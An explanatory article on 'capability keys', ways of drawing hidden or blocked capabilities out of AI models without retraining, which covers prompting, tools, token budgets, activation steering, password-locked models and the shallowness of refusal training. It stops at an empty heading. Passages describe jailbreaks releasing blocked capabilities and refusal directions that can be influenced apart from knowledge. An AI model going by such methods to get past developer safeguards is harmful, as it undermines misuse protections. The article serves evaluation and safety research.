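# Capability keys: unlocking hidden or restricted AI capabilities without retraining

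## What is a capability key?

A capability key is anything that makes an AI model show a capability it otherwise would not, without changing the model's weights. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns input into output. A key can be a sentence added to a question, a reference document, a calculator, more computation, a small change to the model's internal state during a run, or a login that gives access to functions closed to the public.

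In a harmless example, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen1.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems. Without any retraining, the model got 9.2% of the problems right when the prompt requested only the final answer and 64.4% when it encouraged step-by-step reasoning.

Keys matter for AI safety because developers decide whether to release a model partly by testing what it can do. A tester who tried only the first prompt would have estimated this model's arithmetic ability at about a seventh of what it showed with the second. Developers also block some known capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and a person who finds the right key can get past the block.

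### Models, weights and systems

Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass information through many layers of simple connected units. The weights are the strengths of those connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set them in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs the model through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the base model, for instance by training it on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning).

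After that, people use the model, which is called inference. The model receives the user's prompt as part of a context, which also includes any standing instructions from the developer, earlier turns of the conversation and any attached documents. Each layer of the model processes this context by computing intermediate values called activations, which change with the input while the weights stay fixed. Because the output depends on both the weights and the activations, a model with the same weights can answer a question poorly in one context and well in another.

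The AI products that people use are usually more than a model. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A system may include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, so it can refuse requests that its model alone would carry out. It may also include a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps, so the system can do things that the model alone cannot. How much of the system a user can change depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the bare model on their own machines. Otherwise, users can reach the model only through a website or a programming interface (an API), with the developer's filters in between.

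### Possessing a capability and exhibiting it

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give useful definitions of what it means to exhibit a capability and to possess one. They call these definitions informal and say they know of no rigorous ones. An AI system exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. A model possesses a capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability.

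Their example is translating single words from French to English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, because it contains no French. A prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is unreasonable, because a model that knew no French could look the words up. Many real prompts fall between these two. A page of worked examples may remind a model of a skill or teach it one, and the definition is not precise enough to distinguish the two. The step-by-step instruction in the arithmetic test is clearly reasonable, because it contains no arithmetic.

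Balasubramanian and colleagues define a capability differently, and the difference matters. Write m(M; q, p) for the score of model M on question q under prompt p. They count a capability as present when the average score over both questions and prompts reaches a baseline τ and small changes of wording do not upset it:

E<sub>q,p</sub>[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

In the same notation, possession in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense needs only one reasonable prompt p\* that works across the questions:

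E<sub>q</sub>[m(M; q, p\*)] ≥ τ for some reasonable p\*

Suppose one unusual prompt in ten thousand brings out a skill. That prompt barely changes the average over prompts, so the model lacks the skill under the first definition but has it under the second. The second definition is more useful for assessing misuse, because a person who wants the skill needs only that one prompt and can share it with others.

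This definition makes it hard to establish that a model lacks a capability. As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, a tester who fails to bring out a capability cannot rule out that a hard-to-find prompt would have done so. They call a capability hidden when such a prompt exists and some party, such as the developer or an outside auditor, does not know it. The same capability can therefore be hidden from one party and known to another. The developer may know of a capability that is hidden from the auditor, which the paper compares to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions, or a user may accidentally find a prompt that the developer does not know. A capability can also be hidden without anyone intending it. The paper cites a finding by Perez and colleagues (2022) that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated than to everyone else.

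### Latent, restricted and absent capabilities

A latent capability is one that a model has but does not show under ordinary use. For example, Qwen1.5-7B's arithmetic ability is latent when a user asks for only the answer. No developer blocked it, and a plain instruction elicits it.

A restricted capability is one that the developer knows about and blocks for some or all users. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a harmless example, a small language model that works in English for all users but in Spanish only for those with a secret key. Spanish stood in for a capability that a developer might want to restrict, such as advanced virology, which the team could not test on models that small.

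A capability is absent if no key brings it out and the model could acquire it only through training. Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested two Gemma 2 models on GSM8K, and the results show how absent and latent capabilities differ. When asked for bare answers, the model with two billion weights scored 5.8% and the one with nine billion scored 3.0%. When told to reason step by step, the larger model scored 66.6% and the smaller one only 13.3%. Directly adjusting the smaller model's activations raised its score to at most 9.5%. Nobody could have told from the bare-answer scores which model had the latent skill. The skill can only provisionally be called absent in the smaller model, because a key that the researchers did not try might still bring it out.

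Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. A suppressed capability stays in the weights but doesn't show, so it remains restricted and a key may still reach it. Removal would change it from restricted to absent. They judge that most methods in use, including those that train a model on examples of refusal or on human preferences, mainly suppress capabilities.

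### The phrase and its neighbours

"Capability key" is a working label with no settled use in the literature, and writers have used both words in other senses. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a service and grants access to it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) applies that older sense to AI agents, which would carry signed tokens stating which files or tools they may use. Balasubramanian and colleagues use "MasterKey" for a direction in a model's activations that they extract from one model and transfer to another. El Feghali and colleagues' key is a secret for authorised users, similar in purpose to a cryptographic key.

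Several established terms overlap with "capability key." The narrowest is "password," an arbitrary string that somebody has trained a model to respond to, as in the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues built to test evaluators' methods. Most keys are not planted in this way. Researchers had to discover the effect of step-by-step prompting, for example. "Elicitation" is the effort to make a model show the most it can do. It often includes further training, and a key is one possible result.

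A post-training enhancement is an improvement made to a model after its main training, through better prompts, tools or further fine-tuning. Researchers can express its size as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. The term "post-training enhancement" usually excludes anything that defeats a safeguard. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model's safeguards fail. Any jailbreak that releases a blocked capability is a key, but an instruction to reason step by step is a key without being a jailbreak. An approved user's login is also a key but not a jailbreak, because the safeguard is working as its designers intended.

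### Where keys act

The most practical way to sort keys is by the part of the system they act on, because that largely determines who can use them.

| Where the key acts | Harmless example | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | An instruction to reason step by step | The ability to send a prompt |
| Supplied information | A dictionary pasted into the context | The same, plus possession of the information |
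| Tools and scaffold | A calculator, a web browser, a memory that lasts between steps | An API, or a product with the tools built in |
| Computing budget | A longer chain of reasoning, or many attempts at one problem | Money, and limits that the provider leaves open |
| Internal activations | A vector added to the model's internal state | The weights, or the provider's cooperation |
| User credentials | An approved account | Permission from whoever controls access |

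Supplied information and tools fit poorly with Greenblatt and colleagues' condition, because a dictionary provides the capability in question and a calculator does the sums itself. Both are keys in the broad sense, since they let the system do something it did not do before, but success with them is weak evidence about what the weights contain. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore restrict their method to capabilities that prompting could reach, and they warn that tools and further training can add harms the method would not reveal. An evaluator should exclude such keys when studying what a model has learned, but must include them when studying what a malicious customer could do with the finished product.

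Activation steering, the least familiar entry in the table, means adding a vector to a model's internal state while it runs. Balasubramanian and colleagues ran a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on the same questions under two prompts, one asking for bare answers and one encouraging step-by-step reasoning. They subtracted the activations under one prompt from those under the other to get a direction associated with step-by-step reasoning. They then fitted a linear map to translate that direction into the internal space of the smaller Qwen1.5-7B, and added the result at each layer while that model worked from a prompt that still asked for bare answers. The score rose from 9.2% to 56.0% and the answers grew longer, which suggests that the vector triggered the same kind of reasoning as the written instruction. The procedure requires reading and altering activations at every layer, which anyone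 can do with published weights but a customer using a closed model through a text interface cannot.

Unlike the other keys, credentials often work outside the model. A developer may give an approved customer a version with looser filters, which let through prompts that would be blocked for other people. The secret key of El Feghali and colleagues is a borderline case. It is a list of positions, and applying it swaps the positions of about 5% of the model's weights. The values stay the same and unlocking involves no training, but the rearranged model computes a different function from the public one, so the weights are "fixed" only in a loose sense. The team chose this design because a password is ordinary input text, and a person who lacks it can often recover the locked behaviour by other means.

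### Why fine-tuning falls outside

Fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights, can also bring out capabilities that a model did not show. It is not a key, mainly because good performance after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the original model had the capability; the training may have added it. Greenblatt and colleagues make this point about earlier work that stripped models of their safety training, where it was unclear whether fine-tuning had elicited hidden capabilities or reintroduced them. There is less doubt when very few examples are enough, as was often the case in the password-locked experiments, but some remains. A key leaves the weights unchanged, so this doubt applies only to keys that supply information or tools of their own.

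The distinction between capability keys and fine-tuning also matters in practice. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights or to a service for training the model, and a developer can withhold both. But a developer can't sell access to a model without letting customers write prompts, so every closed model is exposed to keys in the input text.

### The safeguards at stake

Siddiqui and colleagues call it capability control when a developer sets limits on a model's behaviour that hold in every context, for honest and hostile users alike. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the measures against misuse that Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, relies on or would like to have. Keys threaten six kinds of these measures.

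- Refusal training, a part of post-training, teaches the model to decline harmful requests.
- Classifiers, which may be separate models or detectors that read the main model's activations, estimate how likely a request or answer is to be harmful so that the system can block it.
- Account monitoring picks out users who repeatedly try to reach dangerous capabilities, and lets the developer restrict them.
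- Removal of knowledge, through filtered training data or later training known as unlearning, aims to leave nothing for a key to bring out, though Shah and colleagues concede that it has so far remained technically elusive.
- Restricted access confines a model with dangerous capabilities to vetted users and approved purposes.
- Release decisions based on tests let a developer do without the other measures when testers find no dangerous capability to guard.

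Developers combine several of these so that one failure does not expose the whole system, a strategy that the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. This strategy protects less against a mistaken release decision. Shah and colleagues describe an inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, which they support with capability tests. A developer that accepts this argument sees no need for mitigations against misuse, so there may be no other safeguard against a key that the testers missed.

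## Why does a trained model have capabilities it does not show?

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict text by many kinds of writers. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that came next. The model learns to continue physics textbooks, forum jokes and rushed homework answers, which call for different knowledge and habits. Given a maths problem, a base model may write a careful solution, a bare guess or another problem, as on an exam sheet. Software usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities, so the model can have a skill in its weights and still show it in only one of fifty attempts.

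Post-training changes these odds. The Interconnects newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that it mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviours that the base model already has. The essay compares this to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then improves the car through months of work on aerodynamics. It gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 in its second version while most of the pre-training stayed the same. That gain alone does not show whether post-training drew out existing skills or taught new ones.

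An older version of the idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis from the paper *LIMA*, holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it a style of answering. Interconnects rejects the word "superficial", because a base model trained on maths problems can learn to write out long reasoning and then score higher on many other tests. Models also kept improving as the number of training examples from one maths dataset grew to 14.3 million, which suggests that later training teaches new material rather than drawing out what a model already knows. The essay replies that most of that gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems has since produced much larger gains. If so few problems are enough, the model probably knew most of the material already. To check, researchers have to measure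 what the base model could do before this training.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the solutions that passed more likely. To test whether the base model could already solve the same problems, researchers give it many attempts at each.

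Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, 87% in a hundred and 99% in 256.

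Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A with probability 0.2 and problem B with probability 0.02. Training raises the probability for A to 0.9 and lowers it for B to zero.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11% | 54% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good on single attempts, but it solves half as many problems over 256 attempts. Pass@k measures what a model can solve within k attempts. A user may get less than that, because someone still has to recognise the right answer among the k.

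### Does reinforcement learning add skills or sharpen old ones?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same crossing in real models. It compared base models with trained versions on maths, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths test called Minerva, a 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

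The team concluded that this training sharpens a model: it moves probability towards solutions that the base model could already write, and loses some rarer ones on the way. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, those that the trained model solved were nearly a subset of those that the base model solved. The team also measured perplexity, which shows how improbable a text is under a model. For a response y of T tokens to a problem x, it is

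PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>))

The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model could readily have produced them. This check covered only two problems and is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did raise the whole curve, so pass@k can detect new skills when training adds them.

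A model can also get a maths answer right by luck, especially over hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K questions that the base model had solved, and for five of six from AIME24. The curves also crossed on coding problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by accident.

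In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) thought luck explained much more. They counted a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and used an eight-billion-weight model to judge the reasoning. On this measure, a trained 32-billion-weight model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

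They also gave a mathematical reason why rewarding correct answers favours sound reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability β. If a share c of the model's solutions is sound, the average reward is cα + (1 − c)β. On average, a sound solution earns (1 − c)(α − β) more than this, and an unsound one earns c(α − β) less. With α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the average reward is 0.27, a sound solution earns 0.63 more and an unsound one 0.07 less. Training therefore makes sound solutions more common.

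This argument is compatible with sharpening, because the model must write some sound solutions before training can favour them. The dispute is about whether a base model's rare correct answers come from sound reasoning, and neither side has strong evidence. Yue and colleagues read solutions to only a few dozen problems, while Wen and colleagues relied on an automated judge that they partly checked by hand.

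There is a simple reason to expect sharpening. GRPO, a common training algorithm, scores each attempt against the others in its group:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − r̄) / σ

Here r<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero (a small constant added to σ prevents division by zero) and the model learns nothing from problems it cannot yet solve.

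Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a way to extend the range of problems a model can solve. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning changed average pass@256 by −0.5 points. They then ran three cycles of finding problems at the edge of what the model could solve, training it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and resuming reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models. The models gained this ability with outside help, much as they do in distillation.

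In other experiments, models gained new skills without a teacher, at least on artificial tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a four-billion-weight Qwen model solved none of a family of programming puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of the test puzzles, which is hard to describe as sharpening. By contrast, in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model that had practised two operations only separately in pre-training scored 0% when a task combined them, and reinforcement learning did not help. Earlier exposure may explain why such results differ. The model in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) had already studied three-step combinations, and reinforcement learning then helped it with new combinations of up to eight steps far more than further imitation of examples did.

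In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled that exposure directly. They trained small models from scratch on artificial problems of two to ten arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. On problems within the original range, pass@1 rose and pass@128 did not, as sharpening predicts. When the reinforcement learning used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve occasionally, pass@128 on harder problems rose by up to 42%. Training on problems far too hard for the models did not reliably help. Skills carried over to another kind of story problem only if pre-training had included enough examples of it: 1% of the data was enough, but 0.1% was not. These models are tiny, with 100 million weights, but the experiment explains why studies of familiar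 maths tests find sharpening and studies of new puzzles find gains beyond it.

The larger released models examined since then mostly show sharpening. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 of them with their starting models on physics and maths and split each gain into three parts: finishing an answer within the token limit, getting finished answers right more reliably, and solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part, called reach, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. When the token limit was tight, most of the change came from finishing. On the problems where training helped most at a limit of 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68% at that limit. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on the same problems. All 20 starting models had already learned long reasoning,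 largely by distillation, so training may have had less left to add.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small maths model. After training, the model solved 29 problems that the base model had got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. The base model solved each of these problems within 64 randomly sampled attempts. However, longer training modestly improved the model's reasoning.

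Sharpening also needs a guide to which answers are correct. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) tried pure sharpening, which concentrates probability on what a model already favours without checking the answers. This brought limited gains on maths, while rewarding the model for solving the task brought larger ones. The difference shows that the reward adds information, though perhaps only about which of the model's existing solutions to prefer. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved and links the outcome to how close the base model already is to solving the task.

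For capability keys, the sharpening results mean that a base model often has skills that a few attempts will miss. They also mean that training for reliability can hide skills in a finished product by making them rarer than they were in its base model.

### Why refusal training leaves the skill in place

Refusal training changes the same probabilities to make some answers rare. The model can learn to refuse through a small change in how it begins its answers. Unlearning might remove the knowledge behind those answers, but refusal training is unlikely to, because the same chemistry or programming is useful for ordinary questions that the developer still wants the model to answer.

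Refusal training can make a skill seem to disappear. Suppose a base model begins to answer a certain request 60% of the time and gets the answer right in half of those cases, so it answers correctly 30% of the time. If refusal training makes it begin to answer only 0.1% of the time, but it is still right in half of those cases, correct answers fall to 0.05%. A tester would see almost none, even though the model is as good at the task as before when it begins to answer.

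*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for why refusal training failed in the chatbots of that time. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and when these aims conflict, the model may comply with a harmful request. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more languages, formats and subjects than refusal training, so a model may understand kinds of requests it never learned to refuse.

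In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions token by token. In replies to harmful requests, the two versions' probabilities differed mainly over the first few tokens and were much the same after that. When the team trained a model on examples that turned back to a refusal partway through, its safeguards became harder to defeat. The concentration of changes in the first few tokens therefore came from the usual training method, which developers can change.

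In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues traced refusal in open chat models largely to a single direction in the models' activations. Wollschläger and colleagues corrected this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), finding several independent directions. In both accounts, researchers can influence refusal separately from the model's knowledge of the refused topics. Siddiqui and colleagues judged in 2026 that most current methods suppress capabilities, which suggests that the basic problem remains.

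### The Master Key hypothesis

If post-training mostly makes a model more likely to use skills it already has, changing the model's activations might do the same without any training. Balasubramanian and colleagues based their steering method, Unlock, on this idea and tested it on a harmless skill, mathematics. Their Master Key hypothesis is that a capability corresponds to a direction in a small part of a model's activation space, and that a linear map can transfer this direction to another model.

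The method starts with two versions of a source model, one that shows the capability (U, for unlocked) and one that does not (L, for locked). They may be one model under two prompts, or a base model and its post-trained version. The researchers run the same n questions through both, record the activations h at the last token of each question, and average the differences:

v<sub>S</sub> = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> [h<sub>U</sub>(q<sub>i</sub>) − h<sub>L</sub>(q<sub>i</sub>)]

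This gives one direction for each layer. It means nothing yet in the target model, whose activations may have a different size and arrangement. To translate it, the researchers run a shared set of questions through the locked source and the target, and compress each model's activations to their k most important dimensions. They then find the matrix W that best turns one compressed set, X<sub>S</sub>, into the other, X<sub>T</sub>:

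W\* = argmin<sub>W</sub> ‖X<sub>S</sub>W − X<sub>T</sub>‖²

Compressing, applying W\* and expanding again together form a single linear map R, so the direction in the target model is v<sub>T</sub> = Rv<sub>S</sub>. While the target model runs, the method adds this direction to the activation h at each layer with strength α, and then restores the activation's original length:

u = h/‖h‖ + α v<sub>T</sub>/‖v<sub>T</sub>‖

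h′ = ‖h‖ · u/‖u‖

A toy example with two questions and two-dimensional activations shows the arithmetic.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, locked | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Source model, unlocked | (2, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Target model, locked | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |

In the source model the differences are (1, 3) and (3, 3), which average to v<sub>S</sub> = (2, 3). The map that turns the source's locked activations into the target's is R(a, b) = (b, 2a), so v<sub>T</sub> = (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a new question produces the activation (8, −6) in the target. Dividing by its length, 10, gives (0.8, −0.6). With α = 0.75, adding α(0.6, 0.8) gives (0.8 + 0.45, −0.6 + 0.6) = (1.25, 0). Restoring the length of 10 gives (10, 0). This changes the activation's direction but not its length or the model's weights.

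Real activations have a thousand dimensions or more, but the differences between the unlocked and locked versions varied along only about four to twelve. This supports the claim that the capability occupies a small part of the space. The method still needed careful tuning, because the best number of questions, number of dimensions and strength varied from model to model. A map with too many dimensions sometimes made a model reason in Chinese about an English question.

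In the step-by-step reasoning experiment described earlier, the vector raised the base Qwen1.5-7B model's score on GSM8K from 9.2% to 56.0%. That nearly matched the instruction-tuned version, which scored 58.1% with a step-by-step prompt. But the base model scored 64.4% with the same prompt, so prompting worked better than the vector here. On MATH, a harder test, the paper's results table shows a gain of only 2.1 points, from 8.0% to 10.1%, although the abstract reports a gain of 12.1 points.

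The second experiment tested whether a vector could bring out ability that prompting had not. The researchers gave every model the step-by-step prompt and took the difference between Qwen3-4B's base and post-trained versions. They translated this difference into a direction for the larger Qwen3-14B base model. Adding it raised that model's score on AGIEval Math, a set of exam questions, from 61.1% to 71.3%. The post-trained Qwen3-14B scored 67.8%, but that comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. The researchers ran the post-trained models without the chat template, the markup that such models learn to expect around a prompt, and the smaller post-trained model scored higher than the larger one, at 75.6%. The gain over the base model is more convincing because both scores come from the same weights and prompt. After the intervention, the model's answers also began with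 a narrower set of phrases, which is what sharpening would produce.

The vector's benefit depended on what the model had learned in pre-training. Gemma-3-12B rose only from 33.1% to 33.7% on AGIEval Math with the vector, while its post-trained version scored 76.7%. Steering may fail to bring out even a skill known to be in the weights, as the poor results on password-locked models show. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* identified a small set of internal features that a trained model needed for arithmetic, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. Adding a single direction may therefore not reproduce everything reinforcement learning does.

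The method also needs access to the activations of both models. Evidence that a direction can transfer between model families is preliminary. Balasubramanian and colleagues tried it only for step-by-step reasoning, from Qwen1.5 to two other families. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% with a direction from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 66.6% with the step-by-step prompt alone. The results table lists the steered runs under the step-by-step prompt, but the text implies that they used the direct prompt, so it is unclear whether the direction raised or lowered the score.

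## How much can prompts, tools and computing time add to a fixed model?

Anyone with an account can change a model's prompt, and many users can add tools or pay for more computing time, but few can alter its activations. Davidson, Denain and colleagues collected published results on such methods in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), when there were few systematic comparisons. They sorted post-training enhancements into five kinds and estimated the gain and cost of each. The gains in the table are multiples of training compute.

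| Kind | Example | Estimated gain | Computing cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | Unchanged |
| Prompting | A few solved examples placed before the question | More than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Scaffolding | LATS, a program that has a model try several actions, rate the results and build on the best | More than 10 on programming | About 80 times higher |
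| Solution choice | A second model rates 100 candidate solutions and submits the best | More than 26 on maths | About 200 times higher |
| Data | A small model trained on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | Unchanged |

Prompting and scaffolding are keys in the strict sense because they require no retraining, whereas data enhancements involve fine-tuning. The survey's examples of tool use also relied on fine-tuning. To build WebGPT, for instance, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on demonstrations of people using a web browser. Many newer models learn to call tools during post-training, and a user can then connect a new tool by describing it in the prompt. Only some methods of solution choice need training. Submitting the most common of several answers doesn't, but a model that rates solutions usually has to learn how.

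### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a trivia test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG). If an enhanced model trained with compute C scores as well as an unenhanced one trained with compute C′, then

CEG = C′ / C

Google trained its PaLM models on equal amounts of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size. On the GSM8K math benchmark, step-by-step prompting improved the model with 62 billion weights more than scaling up to 540 billion weights did. Prompting therefore helped at least as much as using roughly 9 times the training compute (540/62).

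A gain can also be expressed as time. If developers multiply training compute by g each year, a gain of G is worth

t = ln G / ln g

years of growth. At fivefold growth a year, a gain of 10 is worth ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4 years. A gain of 5 is worth one year and a gain of 20 about 1.9 years.

Epoch AI's article of the same title summarises the result as gains of 5 to 20 times for some enhancements, at less than 1% of the cost of training. Prompting has no training cost, but it can make each answer more expensive.

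These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and say they lack high confidence in any single estimate. Many of the figures are lower bounds because the published results included only a few model sizes. The gains also depend heavily on the task, and Toolformer's ranged from more than 20 on factual questions to none on translation, even though it had a translation tool. The estimated gain from step-by-step prompting was smaller when the team repeated the estimate with more recent models. A gain of 10 on one test does not make a model as useful overall as one trained with ten times the compute, since extra training usually helps with many tasks at once. The measure is also not meaningful for tasks that a bare model cannot do at all, such as operating laboratory equipment.

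### METR's agent study

In a 2024 case study, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, directly measured how much enhancements improved performance on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. The base version of GPT-4, in a simple scaffold that let it run commands, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after more post-training, succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold.

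METR then improved the prompts and added tools for browsing and editing files. In its most elaborate version, the agent generated eight possible actions at each step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose one. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the overall improvement therefore came from OpenAI's fine-tuning rather than from keys. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

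METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once the developer has trained the model well for such work. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which may have exaggerated the effect of OpenAI's training. It also left out several known techniques and could not train GPT-4 freely, so a more determined group might have gained more than eight points. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and performance had levelled off by that point, though newer models behave differently.

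### Larger token budgets

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during one attempt. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Irregular, an AI security company. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction, which replaces old parts of the context with a summary so that the model can keep working past its context limit. Models released from November 2025 onwards benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

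The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Gaining the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An individual can afford a single run, but an evaluator has to pay for many tasks and several attempts at each.

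Larger token budgets also raise estimates of how long a task a model can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimated the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a small budget cuts them off first. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model finished The Last Ones, an exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours.

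Other subjects benefited less evenly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 the same simple scaffold, compaction and many chances to submit an answer. They compared the models' results at typical evaluation compute budgets with those at larger ones.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
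|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Gains on the two software tests were small partly because the budgets were already large. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on these tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the small budget typically used. AISI suggests that extra computing time helps most when a model can check its work, for example by running code, and little when feedback is weak.

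The scoring also favoured large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct, much as pass@k does for separate attempts. In half the runs, they also told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. Such feedback is often available to someone testing whether a program works, but usually not to someone using a model to answer hard questions.

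### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

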